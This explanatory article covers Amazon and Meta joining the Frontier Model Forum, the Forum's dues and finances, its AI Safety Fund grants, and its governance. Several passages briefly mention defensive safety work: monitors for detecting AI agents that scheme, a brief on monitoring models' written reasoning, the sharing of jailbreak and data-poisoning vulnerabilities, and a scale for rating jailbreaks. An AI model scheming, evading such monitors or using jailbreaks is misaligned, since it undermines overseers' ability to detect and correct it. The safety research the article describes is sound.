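# Amazon and Meta's 2024 entry into the Frontier Model Forum, and who pays for the Forum

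## The Forum and what was announced in May 2024

On 20 May 2024 the Frontier Model Forum announced that Amazon and Meta were joining its four founders, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, bringing its membership to six. The Forum is a US non-profit through which large AI developers work together on the safety of frontier AI, a loose term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Its member companies fund it.

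The Forum wrote that Amazon and Meta had "committed to meaningfully contributing to its mission", but it did not specify an amount of money or a number of years. How much this commitment means depends partly on what kind of body the Forum is and what it asks of its members.

### Founding and legal form

The founders launched the Forum on 26 July 2023 with a joint statement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*. They had recently promised the White House to lower the risks of their products through measures such as watermarking and sharing best practices, according to MediaPost's *Meta And Amazon Join Frontier Model Forum For AI Safety*. The joint statement listed four objectives: safety research; best practices; sharing knowledge with governments, academics and civil society; and support for applications that address problems such as climate change and cancer. At launch, the founders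 had not yet written a charter or decided how to govern and fund the Forum, and they promised an advisory board with a range of backgrounds. They announced Chris Meserole as executive director in October 2023.

Today the Frontier Model Forum describes its work under three mandates. It identifies best practices and supports standards development, advances the science of AI safety and security, and helps companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. The fourth objective from 2023, beneficial applications, has no mandate of its own. The Forum concentrates on large risks to public safety, chiefly the possibility that AI models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or mount advanced cyber attacks.

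The Forum is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business leagues and trade associations. Unlike a 501(c)(3) charity, which must serve the public, a 501(c)(6) may serve its members' common interests, though it may not operate for profit or distribute its earnings to them. Federal law also lets it lobby much more freely than a charity can, but the Forum has a policy against lobbying. Meserole (2026) restated that policy in *The AI Security Landscape*, his written testimony to a House subcommittee, and promised not to advocate specific policy measures. He runs the Forum under an operating board that includes representatives of the member firms.

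The Forum's legal form allows it to be an ordinary trade association, but the stated policy it adopted for itself is to behave more like a public-interest body. Both facts matter to the dispute over its independence.

### What counts as frontier, and who may join

Membership has always depended on the Forum's definition of "frontier model", which has changed. In 2023 the founders defined frontier models as large, versatile machine-learning models whose abilities "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this excludes every existing model, because none can surpass the most advanced one. The founders presumably had the next generation in mind. But they required members to both develop and deploy frontier models, and a model is no longer next-generation once it is deployed.

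The Frontier Model Forum's current membership definition avoids the puzzle. Under it, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, on either ordinary performance benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. A model released in June, for example, has to outperform only models that were already in wide use the previous June, even if it is worse than everything rivals have released since. A company can therefore trail the leader by up to about a year and still qualify. The Forum says this is intentional because it wants to include more firms than those at the very front.

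The capability rule is one of three tests for admission, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets out more fully. An applicant must give evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. This "or" is looser than the founders' original "develop and deploy", and would admit a firm that was strong at running models for customers but not at building them.

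To pass the test of its safety record, a firm must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must show that it assesses the safety of its models throughout their life, through processes that could delay or suspend a release. It must also show that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of how frontier AI affects society. Most of these requirements concern whether a process exists, so a company could meet the one on delays without ever having delayed a release.

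Finally, the applicant must intend to contribute. In 2023 this meant being willing to take part in joint initiatives and to support the "development and functioning" of the Forum. Under the more specific terms on the membership page, members commit to joining workshops and activities and to supporting the Forum's safety efforts financially for at least three years.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's May 2024 summary, Amazon and Meta each had to show that they were "actively building toward or deploying" frontier models and had a record of building safety mitigations into their development process. The phrase "building toward" is broad enough to include a firm that does not yet have a frontier model. The Forum did not describe the evidence either company supplied, so an outsider cannot tell how demanding the review was.

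### Meta's absence in 2023

Meta's entry attracted notice partly because people had already drawn conclusions from its absence. At the launch, Harrison Dupré pointed out in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI* that the founders had left out Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's new AI company. She thought Meta might have some grounds for complaint, since it had advanced models on the way. But she objected mainly to the whole arrangement, which she called "mostly symbolic" for the time being because the members were for-profit companies with a financial reason to ship products, and no government could enforce the Forum's rules through fines or prosecutions.

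A commenter in an online discussion of the launch took the opposite view, arguing from Meta's absence that the Forum was not toothless. The commenter had liked the founding statement on first reading and liked it much more after noticing that Meta was not a party to it. If Meta stayed out, the commenter reasoned, membership must require giving up some risky conduct that Meta wanted to keep. The commenter also expected Meta to get bad publicity as the only major US developer outside the Forum. But the commenter thought the Forum was nowhere near sufficient if AI systems turn out to be very hard to align with human intentions, and saw some danger that it would breed complacency.

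This argument infers a lot from Meta's absence. The founders did not say whether they had invited Meta, and they welcomed any organisation that met their criteria. Meta might have refused, the founders might have judged it unready, or four companies that were already talking might have moved first. The commenter also overlooked Amazon's absence. The 2023 criteria did not require members to give up any particular practice. For instance, they did not mention releasing a model's weights for anyone to download, as Meta had done with Llama 2 that same month.

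Ten months later Meta was a member, so its absence could no longer be cited as evidence of strict terms. Meta may have changed its conduct to qualify, but neither the Forum nor Meta named any practice that Meta had dropped. It seems more likely that Meta's absence in 2023 was never good evidence of strict terms, in which case its joining is not good evidence that the Forum relaxed them.

### What Amazon and Meta said, and what they promised

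Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented membership as a continuation of Meta's work on a "safer and open AI ecosystem". In a statement the Forum published, he said Meta wanted to work out good practice with other companies and share it "to help keep our products and models safe". He added that this collaboration would help build AI for needs from healthcare to climate change, an aim that resembles the fourth objective the Forum set in 2023.

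David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel and head of global public policy, said Amazon would work with industry partners to advance the "science, standards, and best practices" of AI safety and security. He also committed to keep "driving innovation" while protecting consumers. Meserole, speaking for the Forum, welcomed both firms and looked forward to working with each on the science and practice of AI safety.

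Neither executive mentioned money. The Forum was a little more concrete about the work, saying it expected each firm to help develop best practices and advance safety science, and that sharing lessons between members was central to how it operates. But it gave no amount for either company's contribution and no multi-year term. It also announced no gift from either to the AI Safety Fund, a separate pool of grant money for safety research that the four founders and several philanthropic donors had set up in late 2023. MediaPost reported that critics had already faulted the Forum for a lack of specifics in its goals, and that the members' commitments sidestepped stricter rules in bills then before Congress, including the No Robot Bosses Act.

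Neither Amazon nor Meta has published a pledge of its own with a sum or an end date. The closest thing to a multi-year pledge is a general rule on the Frontier Model Forum's membership page, which requires every member to support the Forum financially for at least three years. The rule was in place by September 2024, four months after Amazon and Meta joined, and probably applied to them from the start. If it did, and if the three years began on the day of the announcement, their minimum commitment lasts until May 2027. The Forum has since restated the requirement without the three-year minimum. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) requires only "clear intentions to contribute".

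### The Seoul commitments, a day later

On 21 May 2024 Amazon and Meta also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit. The commitments are separate from Forum membership, though the two are easy to confuse because the dates are close and Zapolsky spoke for Amazon on both occasions.

Sixteen companies from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East signed the commitments at Seoul (Besley, 2024, *Global AI tech companies agree to set of safety outcomes*). Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its frontier models, including misuse by bad actors. The framework had to set thresholds, which are levels of severe risk that the company would consider intolerable unless it could reduce them, and explain how the company would stay below them. If no mitigation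 could keep a model below its threshold, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (AWSInsider, 2024). They were to publish their frameworks in time for the next summit, in France in February 2025. Developers now usually call such a document a frontier AI framework.

That is a stricter promise about conduct than anything in the Forum's admission tests. The Seoul signatories said they would hold back a release in certain circumstances, whereas the Forum asks for a review process that might lead to one being held back. But the promise was voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes the text as a private-sector proposal that no authority has enacted.

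There was already reason for caution about voluntary promises. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access. The responsible British ministry told Computer Weekly that the agreements "speak for themselves" when asked whether voluntary commitments were enough.

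Signatories did not have to be members of the Forum. The Forum had six members that day, so at least ten of the sixteen signatories came from outside it, and more organisations had joined the list by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). This makes it harder to credit the Forum with what Amazon and Meta did next, because both had promised two governments that they would publish a safety framework, and that promise did not depend on joining the Forum.

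### Membership since 2024

The Forum has not grown since. In his testimony of 4 June 2026, Meserole named six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Publications* page, which has entries up to 31 July 2026, lists no announcement of a new member after May 2024. xAI, whose absence Harrison Dupré noted at the launch, is still not a member.

Amazon and Meta have the same formal standing as the founders. Each of the six firms fills one seat on the board. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum listed Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services and Polina Zvyagina, Meta's director of AI policy and governance, among the directors.

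## What members pay, and what goes to the AI Safety Fund

Amazon and Meta took seats on the Forum's board and, like its other members, pay dues. These cover the Forum's staff, lawyers, workshops and publications. The membership criteria do not require firms to give to the separate AI Safety Fund as well. The Forum does not publish each firm's dues, but its accounts for two years are detailed enough to estimate them.

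### The first year's accounts

Most US non-profits must file an annual return, the Form 990, and make it public. The Forum's first return covers 1 July 2023 to 30 June 2024. Siviq, a website that compiles the filings of US non-profits, reproduces it line by line.

The Forum reported $2,000,000 in membership dues, $1,096 in other income, and no donations or grants. This agrees with the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, which states that fees from member firms fund the Forum. The return does not show how much each firm paid. A non-profit that receives large donations normally has to attach a schedule of them, but the Forum classed its dues as programme service revenue, meaning money it earned through its own activities, and attached no such schedule.

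Expenses came to $1,026,420, about half of the dues. The Forum ended the year with net assets of $974,676. That figure includes $500,000 it was still owed on 30 June 2024, because the Forum uses accrual accounting, which records income when an organisation earns it, even if the money arrives later. It held $403,356 in cash and savings, enough for nearly five months at the year's average rate of spending.

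The Forum spent so little partly because it started late. Meserole began work in October 2023 and hired the first employee in March 2024. Pay and benefits cost $401,888 over the year, legal fees $202,278, advertising $165,105 and travel $73,882. The return gives two figures for Meserole's pay, $88,172 and $288,172. The lower one probably covers only the last months of 2023, because the form reports individuals' pay by calendar year. Siviq uses the lower figure when it ranks the Forum's top salary against those of similar non-profits, so its ranking understates the salary.

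An accounting firm prepared the return, but no independent accountant had audited or reviewed the Forum's financial statements. The Forum's annual report also gives revenue of $2,000,000 for its first year, which lends some support to the return's main figure.

That year has different names in the two documents, so a reader could count the same $2 million twice. The tax authority names a return after the year in which the period begins, so this is the 2023 return, and the Forum's notes in it refer to "FY 2023". In its annual report, the Forum appears to name each year after the one in which it ends, which makes the same twelve months FY2024.

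| | July 2023 to June 2024 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name on the tax form | 2023 | 2024 |
| Name in the annual report | FY2024 | FY2025 |
| Revenue | $2,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Member firms | Four until 20 May 2024, then six | Six |
| Total expenses | $1,026,420 | Not published in the annual report |
| Share spent on programmes (probable year) | 55% | 61% |
| Share spent on administration (probable year) | 42% | 35% |
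| Share spent on development (probable year) | 3% | 4% |

### What Amazon and Meta probably pay

The Forum had four members for nearly all of the first year and six for the whole of the second. If only the four founders paid the first year's $2 million, they paid an average of $500,000 each. The second year's $3 million also averages $500,000 across six firms. The simplest explanation is a flat fee of $500,000 a year, in which case Amazon and Meta together added about $1 million a year and raised the Forum's income by half.

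This is an inference, since neither the Forum nor any member has published a fee. The $500,000 unpaid at the end of the first year fits it well, because one founder would have owed that amount if the other three had paid. The return also lists no director from Amazon or Meta, although both had joined almost six weeks before the year closed, which weakly suggests that their paid membership began with the new financial year in July.

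But the same totals could arise in other ways. Trade associations often charge larger companies more, and the Forum may too. If the founders had raised their dues to $600,000 each in the second year, the newcomers would have needed to pay only $300,000 each to bring the total to $3 million.

Amazon and Meta may also have paid something for the last weeks of the first year. The return does not list who owed the $500,000, so it could have been the two companies' first bill, at $250,000 each. In that case, the founders had paid only $375,000 each. It seems more likely that one founder paid late, but the accounts are consistent with either explanation.

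The revenue figure for the second year is also less certain. The Forum calls it "operating revenue" without saying how much came from dues, and it may have rounded the figure. In the first year, rounding made almost no difference and the Forum had hardly any income besides dues, but that may not have been true a year later.

The next tax return should separate dues from other income, though it is unlikely to divide the dues by firm. It was due in November 2025, or in May 2026 with the usual extension, but in June 2026 Siviq still listed the first return as the most recent.

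If the three-year rule on the Frontier Model Forum's membership page applied to Amazon and Meta, and the fee stayed at $500,000 a year, each had to pay at least $1.5 million in total.

### How the Forum spends the dues

The Forum's annual report divides its spending into programmes, administration and development. The shares appear to be 55%, 42% and 3% for FY2024, and 61%, 35% and 4% for FY2025. The order of the figures suggests which year is which, and a higher administrative share in the earlier year would fit a new organisation, which has to spend heavily on lawyers, hiring and policies before it can run much of a programme.

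If so, the Forum spent about $565,000 on programmes in its first year and $431,000 on administration. It reported in the return that the programme work consisted of writing best practices and issue briefs on frontier AI safety and hosting working groups with member firms. The remaining $31,000 or so went on development, which in a non-profit usually means raising money. The Forum listed new membership criteria and an application process under development. It was preparing to admit more firms, and to collect their dues, the same year Amazon and Meta joined.

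Readers cannot check these shares against the tax return, because the Forum left blank the columns that divide expenses between programmes, management and fundraising. The tax authority requires only certain kinds of non-profit to fill them in.

It is harder to say what the extra income paid for in the second year, because the annual report gives shares of spending for FY2025 but no total. If the Forum spent all $3 million, about $1.8 million went on programmes, more than three times as much as the year before. If it again spent only half its income, programmes received closer to $900,000, and much of what the newcomers paid went into reserves. Programme spending probably rose in either case.

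On its first return, the Forum also reported that any lobbying it did was in-house and cost $2,000 or less, which is consistent with its policy against lobbying.

### The donors to the AI Safety Fund

The Forum paid no grants in the year to June 2024, although the AI Safety Fund announced its first round of grants that April, so the fund's grants were not passing through the Forum's accounts. The Meridian Institute, a separate US non-profit, was running the fund.

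The Forum and its partners announced the fund in October 2023. AI Singapore's *Frontier Model Forum updates*, a repost of the announcement, puts the initial funding at more than $10 million. The money came from the Forum's four founders and from philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Later donor lists name Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, instead of Schmidt.

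The announcement did not break the $10 million down by donor, so the four companies cannot be credited with all of it. The published figures do not show whether they gave most of it or only a small part.

The founders connected the fund to a promise they had made at the White House earlier in 2023 to make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities in their AI systems. The money was mainly for new ways of evaluating models and for red teaming, in which people try to make a model fail or misbehave. Meridian was to have help from an advisory committee that included independent experts, people from AI companies and people with grant-making experience.

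The Forum called the fund a $12 million initiative in its annual report at the end of 2025, but its *AI Safety Fund* page still listed "$10 million+" in August 2026. The two figures are compatible, but the Forum has not explained whether donors added about $2 million or whether $12 million is a more exact count of the original money.

That page names the same four companies and four philanthropic donors, and neither Amazon nor Meta is among them. The October 2023 announcement said more contributions were expected from other partners, and Amazon and Meta, two large companies that joined the Forum seven months later, would have been obvious candidates. They may have given without being listed, but they are documented only as dues-paying members, so the grants described below should not be credited to them.

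### The first round and the Virology Capabilities Test

The fund gave its first grants to researchers it had approached, and planned to hold open calls later. The grants were for new methods of evaluating the capabilities and risks of frontier models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, published in April 2024. The fund would pay only for research on models that had already been deployed, so researchers could not use the money to test a model before its release, when a bad result could most easily delay the release.

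Twelve recipients shared $4 million, an average of about $333,000 each. Their projects covered biosafety evaluations, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to identify deceptive AI behaviour.

The Forum's most prominent example of the fund's work is the Virology Capabilities Test. A team at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed it to help find out whether a frontier model could enable malicious people to do dangerous work with viruses. In June 2025, the Forum reported in its *Latest from the FMF* that the test had been finished earlier that year.

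The test has 322 questions on laboratory methods that have both beneficial and harmful uses. It measures whether a model can help troubleshoot a procedure, such as by working out what went wrong and what to change. A person can have the published instructions for an experiment and still be unable to make it work. Someone with years of laboratory experience can often spot the mistake, and a model that could do the same would remove one of the obstacles for a less experienced person.

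Experts validated the test. Its questions come with original photographs and micrographs (pictures taken through a microscope), so a model has to interpret visual evidence as well as text. Using original images should also make it less likely that the material was in the model's training data. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers working on biological risks from AI can obtain the questions.

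A high score would show that a model gives good answers to difficult practical questions, but not that a novice could use those answers to complete an experiment, which also takes equipment, materials and manual skill. To measure that, researchers have to run an uplift study, which compares how well people do with and without a model's help.

The Forum also highlights a project by Nemesys Insights on threats from bacteria. Nemesys divided the path to a biological attack into steps and wrote about 1,000 prompts to test whether models assist with those steps, so that developers can see where safeguards matter most. At the time of the annual report, Nemesys had not released the prompts, pending a review of whether publishing them would give attackers dangerous information.

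### Meridian's closure and the second round

The fund opened its second round in November 2024 with public calls for proposals. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity sought research on the risks of using AI in biology and on ways to make that use safer. It limited grants to $600,000 and projects to one year. Other calls covered cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), and synthetic content.

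Before the fund had announced any winners, its manager, the Meridian Institute (2025), announced on 12 May 2025 that it would wind down because of a "financial crisis". It attributed the crisis to a shrinking pipeline of projects and the funding climate for US non-profits, and its board chair also blamed recent shifts in policy. Meridian planned to finish its projects or, where possible, transfer them to other institutions. The Forum dates the announcement to June 2025 and says that it began managing the fund directly afterwards. The Forum, whose members include the fund's corporate donors, now runs a fund whose administrator it had previously described as independent.

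The Forum awarded the second round in November 2025, a year after the biosecurity call. Meridian's closure may explain some of the delay, although the Forum does not say so. Eleven recipients shared more than $5.2 million, an average of at least $470,000 each. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published that December, says they were chosen from over 100 proposals.

Several of the grants concern AI agents. Apollo Research is building monitors to detect scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues its own aims. The monitors use only the agent's behavior, not its internal workings. The University of Toronto is studying how sanctions could regulate groups of interacting agents. In cybersecurity, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is evaluating the risks from agents that can operate a computer, and Morgan State University is comparing how people perform with and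 without AI tools. The biology projects include work at the California Institute of Technology on detecting dangerous proteins designed to mimic others.

SecureBio and Nemesys both received money again. SecureBio is now testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, a step beyond asking a model for advice. Nemesys is preparing another benchmark and its own uplift study. None of the eleven project titles mentions synthetic content, even though the fund had issued a call for proposals on it.

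### What the grants add up to

The two rounds total a little over $9.2 million. In his letter in the annual report, however, Meserole wrote that the Forum had "allocated more than $10m in funding" through its partnership with the AI Safety Fund, about $800,000 more than that total. He presented the funding as progress over the past year, although the first round dates from 2024.

He may have included the cost of running the fund, or quoted its total size instead of the amount awarded. The annual report also mentions "direct funding to grantees" alongside the Forum's support for the fund. If that means grants outside the two rounds, they might account for the difference, but the Forum gives no amount for them.

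The amount left is uncertain for the same reason. If the fund had $12 million and spent money only on the two rounds, about $2.8 million remained at the end of 2025. If Meserole's figure is right, less than $2 million remained. Administrative costs would reduce either sum. The Forum plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety research. In August 2026, its page on the fund still listed only two rounds.

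The Forum's future tax returns may be harder to compare with its first one now that it manages the fund. If the second round of grants passed through the Forum's accounts, the return for July 2025 to June 2026 will show more than $5 million in grants, and perhaps a jump in income from money Meridian handed over. Neither would mean that members' dues had risen.

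## The case that wider industry funding strengthens the Forum

The case for a larger Forum begins with the fact that companies building frontier models never publish much of what they know about how they trained them, what their own tests found and how users have tried to misuse them. In their 2023 founding statement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, and OpenAI said the Forum would draw on its members' technical and operational expertise "to benefit the entire AI ecosystem". The Forum made the same point about Amazon and Meta when they joined, and called itself "uniquely suited" to the work as the only industry-supported body devoted to frontier AI safety.

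A shared practice is also worth more when more developers follow it. A commenter on the founding statement argued that the Forum's main value was in having a sizable number of developers show which new evaluations and standards were workable, so that governments could quickly require them of everyone. On this view, six companies provide better evidence than four, particularly if their businesses differ, as Meta's did because it released model weights. The Forum may not stay at the centre of that process, since Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that three of its founders plan a separate body.

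Warnings about threats also spread further in a larger group. With four members, a company that discovers a way around its safeguards can alert three others. With six, it can alert five, and the number of pairs that can exchange warnings rises from six to fifteen. But this arithmetic probably overstates the gain. Each new member is also another competitor, and according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), sharing depends heavily on trust and quickly loses value if participants fear legal liability or a loss of competitive advantage.

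Only the last part of the case is about money. Expert groups that meet regularly need someone to run them year after year, and dues can pay for that, while a one-year research grant would not. But the Forum's first-year dues, which probably all came from the founders, were about twice what it spent, so it did not need Amazon's and Meta's money to keep its first staff, though it could use the money to grow. The other arguments support having more companies take part, but not necessarily having more of them pay.

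### The agenda before and after May 2024

The founders set out an ambitious research agenda in July 2023. It included adversarial robustness (how well a model withstands inputs designed to make it misbehave), mechanistic interpretability (working out which computations inside a model produce its behaviour) and scalable oversight (ways to supervise models on tasks that people cannot easily check). It also covered access for independent researchers, emergent behaviours and anomaly detection. The founders planned to focus most at first on a public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks.

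Thirteen months later, on 29 August 2024, the Frontier Model Forum reported a quite different list of five workstreams. Three dealt with particular threats. The biology workstream had a standing group of members' biosafety experts, and the cyber workstream had a similar group of people who model and test for cyber threats. The security workstream covered protecting the models themselves from attackers.

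The other two workstreams were more general. One covered how to evaluate models, including how much testing is enough and whether to measure the total risk from a model or only the risk it adds to what people can already do. The other covered frontier AI frameworks, the companies' published safety plans. By the 2025 annual report, the Forum no longer listed evaluations as a separate workstream and grouped its general briefs on evaluations with the frameworks.

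| Priority in July 2023 | Closest later work by the Forum |
|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Exchange of jailbreaks between members from 2025; a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks in late 2026 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | No publication devoted to it by July 2026 |
| Scalable oversight | A brief on monitoring models' written reasoning, January 2026 |
| Independent research access | A technical report on third-party assessments, August 2025 |
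| Emergent behaviours and anomaly detection | No publication devoted to it by July 2026 |
| Public library of evaluations and benchmarks | Briefs on how to evaluate models; datasets the Forum had not released by February 2026 |

The narrower agenda produced more specific work. In biology, the Forum began in December 2024 by sorting the available safety evaluations by method and subject. A brief in March 2025 divided evaluation results into those a developer should make public, those it should share only with trusted experts and those it should keep private. Another, in May 2025, described a core biosafety threshold, the point at which a model's biological abilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. The Forum presented this threshold as an emerging consensus in the industry. Such agreement is useful because companies cannot compare their thresholds if they define the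 term differently, but it does not oblige any company to act when a model reaches the threshold.

The Forum's work on frameworks went furthest. After briefs on their components and thresholds, it published five technical reports on how to put them into practice. The fifth, from February 2026, covers advanced cyber risks, and in it the Forum reports that every member firm has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. That includes Amazon and Meta, although both had promised at Seoul to publish one anyway.

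Research on understanding and supervising models became much harder to find among the Frontier Model Forum's publications. The Forum lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to July 2026, and none has "interpretability" or "scalable oversight" in its title. The closest is a brief on chain of thought monitorability, published in January 2026, two and a half years after the founding statement. It covers whether people can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The AI Safety Fund supported some related research instead, notably Apollo Research's work on scheming.

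The companies may still pursue these subjects on their own, as several members do with interpretability. The Forum may have decided it could add more on biological and cyber risks, where companies have reasons not to publish and so need another way to exchange findings.

The same reasoning helps explain what happened to the public library. A benchmark for general reasoning can be published safely, but detailed questions about making pathogens might help the people they are meant to stop. The Forum now plans to circulate some tools it considers too sensitive to publish. Members and other trusted recipients would benefit, but independent researchers who had hoped to use the library of 2023 would get much less.

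### Whether Amazon and Meta caused the change

The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Amazon and Meta helped the Forum do more. The Forum published two issue briefs in the ten months before they joined and eight in the ten months after. It announced the five workstreams just over three months after they joined, at about the time their dues probably began to raise its income.

But the founders had been moving in this direction since 2023. That October, the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* reported that some members had already discovered AI capabilities relevant to national security, and that the founders were developing a process for telling one another about such discoveries. The Forum's *Year in Review* (2023) described workstreams the Forum was setting up with its four founding members and promised white papers for 2024. The AI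 Safety Fund's first grants, which the Forum announced seven weeks before Amazon and Meta joined, included money for biosafety evaluations.

Staffing could explain much of the extra output. Meserole hired the first employee in March 2024, and one person could hardly have run five workstreams and written a series of briefs. The first two briefs after the expansion came out on 31 July 2024, ten weeks after it was announced, so the Forum may well have begun them while it still had four members.

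The Seoul commitments explain the Forum's work on frameworks better than Amazon and Meta joining does. The Forum linked that work to the commitments in August 2024. The four founders had also signed them, and would have wanted a common approach by the February 2025 deadline even if Amazon and Meta had not joined.

Governments were also asking about these risks. In February 2024 the Forum joined a consortium that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had formed to develop ways of measuring AI safety, according to the Forum's *FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member*. Later that year it sent comments to US officials on the misuse of dual-use models (those with both beneficial and harmful applications) and on AI models for chemistry and biology. Those consultations came after the expansion, so they can explain why the Forum kept working on these subjects, but not why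 it first chose them.

Amazon and Meta probably did not choose the new agenda, but they may have helped the Forum carry it out faster by paying dues and lending experts to the working groups. The public record does not show how much of any speedup came from the new members and how much from the new staff, because both arrived within a few months of each other.

### The information-sharing agreement

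The clearest gain from having six members is an agreement that all of them signed. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, published in March 2025, describes a voluntary arrangement for exchanging information about serious risks to national security and public safety. It covers three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security. They include jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, and data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the material a model learns from.
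- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. A member might describe a likely attacker, a route of attack or technical signs that an attack is under way.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyber attacks, or operating autonomously.

The Forum had spent about a year working with the firms' experts and lawyers on the scope and legal protections. Lawyers mattered because competitors can break antitrust law by exchanging confidential information. The Forum had also tried sharing information on a small scale, using material its members were already publishing. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaking vulnerabilities, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms.

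Recipients may use shared information only for safety and security. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, designing evaluations and planning for incidents. A company may generate training data from the information, but only to fix known safety gaps. The limits are meant to reassure a firm that its rivals will not use its warnings to improve their products, although the Forum has not explained publicly how it would detect violations.

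Almost a year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (2026) reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should respond to dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, along with datasets for testing those responses.

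The update gave no count of the exchanges, either in total or by firm. In May 2026 the Forum added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not describe any of them. It named Amazon and Meta among the six companies in the pilot. So both can receive warnings through a channel that would not have included them in 2023, but outsiders cannot tell how many warnings, if any, they have contributed.

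Some outsiders had hoped for a broader exchange. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* suggested that the Forum, "if effective", could give companies a private channel for safety research they were reluctant to publish. The commenter thought lawyers and communications staff might let a company send other developers a sensitive finding that they would refuse to publish. The agreement achieves part of this, since a company can use it to warn others of a newly discovered dangerous capability. But a new method for supervising models would not obviously fall into any of the three categories.

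The Forum now plans to pilot the exchange with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. If the pilot works, it will weaken one argument for wider funding, because companies could give and receive warnings without paying dues. But someone would still have to pay for the secure systems and legal work, which members currently fund.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

The Forum's most recent joint product is a method for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The Forum released the first version in late 2026 in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Some jailbreaks yield answers of little practical use, while others could give an attacker dangerous cyber capabilities. If companies rate the same jailbreak differently, they struggle to compare findings and may fix a minor problem before a major one. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades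 AI jailbreaks*, likened the method to CVSS, the standard system for scoring software flaws.

The framework combines four scores for a jailbreak. Capability gain and capability scope measure what it unlocks, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how readily someone could use and find it. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

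A wide membership should help most with this sort of work, since a common scale is of little use to a company whose rivals ignore it. The work is also the best-documented case of a newcomer contributing expertise as well as dues. Hart Rossman, a vice president of security at Amazon Web Services, said in the release that Amazon "was glad to contribute to the framework's development". The Forum also quoted executives from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI.

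It quoted nobody from Meta, but Meta may still have contributed to the work, since Anthropic's statement thanked security experts "across member companies" without naming them. Meserole still listed Meta as a member of the Forum in June 2026.

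## The case that industry funding limits the Forum's independence

The six companies that pay for the Frontier Model Forum also appoint its board, and the Forum's guidance is about how those companies should behave. A staff member drafting a brief on safety thresholds knows that the companies fund the Forum's salaries and can guess which thresholds they would find too expensive. The brief could therefore be weaker even if no company asked for a change.

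Influence of that kind leaves few records. The Forum's accounts show how much power its member firms have over it, but a tax return or an annual report would not record a director's objection to a draft. The accounts therefore cannot show whether a member firm has ever blocked or softened the Forum's work.

### Who controls the board

The Forum has one class of voting members, and each may appoint one director, according to the tax return that Siviq reproduces. The board can make governance decisions without anyone else's approval. When Amazon and Meta joined, they gained two of six company seats, and the founders' share fell from 100% to two-thirds.

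The firms probably control admissions too. The Forum wrote in the return that voting members have "the exclusive right to appoint members", though it was answering a question about the board and may have meant board members. Either way, the companies' directors oversee the staff who would handle an application.

The return reports five voting directors and classes four as "independent", a term that could mislead readers. On the tax form, a director is independent if the non-profit does not employ them and has no significant financial dealings with them or their family. A Microsoft executive on the Forum's board can therefore qualify, because Microsoft pays their salary. The four were almost certainly the founders' representatives, and the fifth was probably Meserole, whom the return lists as both a director and an officer. If so, everyone on the board worked for a member firm or for the Forum.

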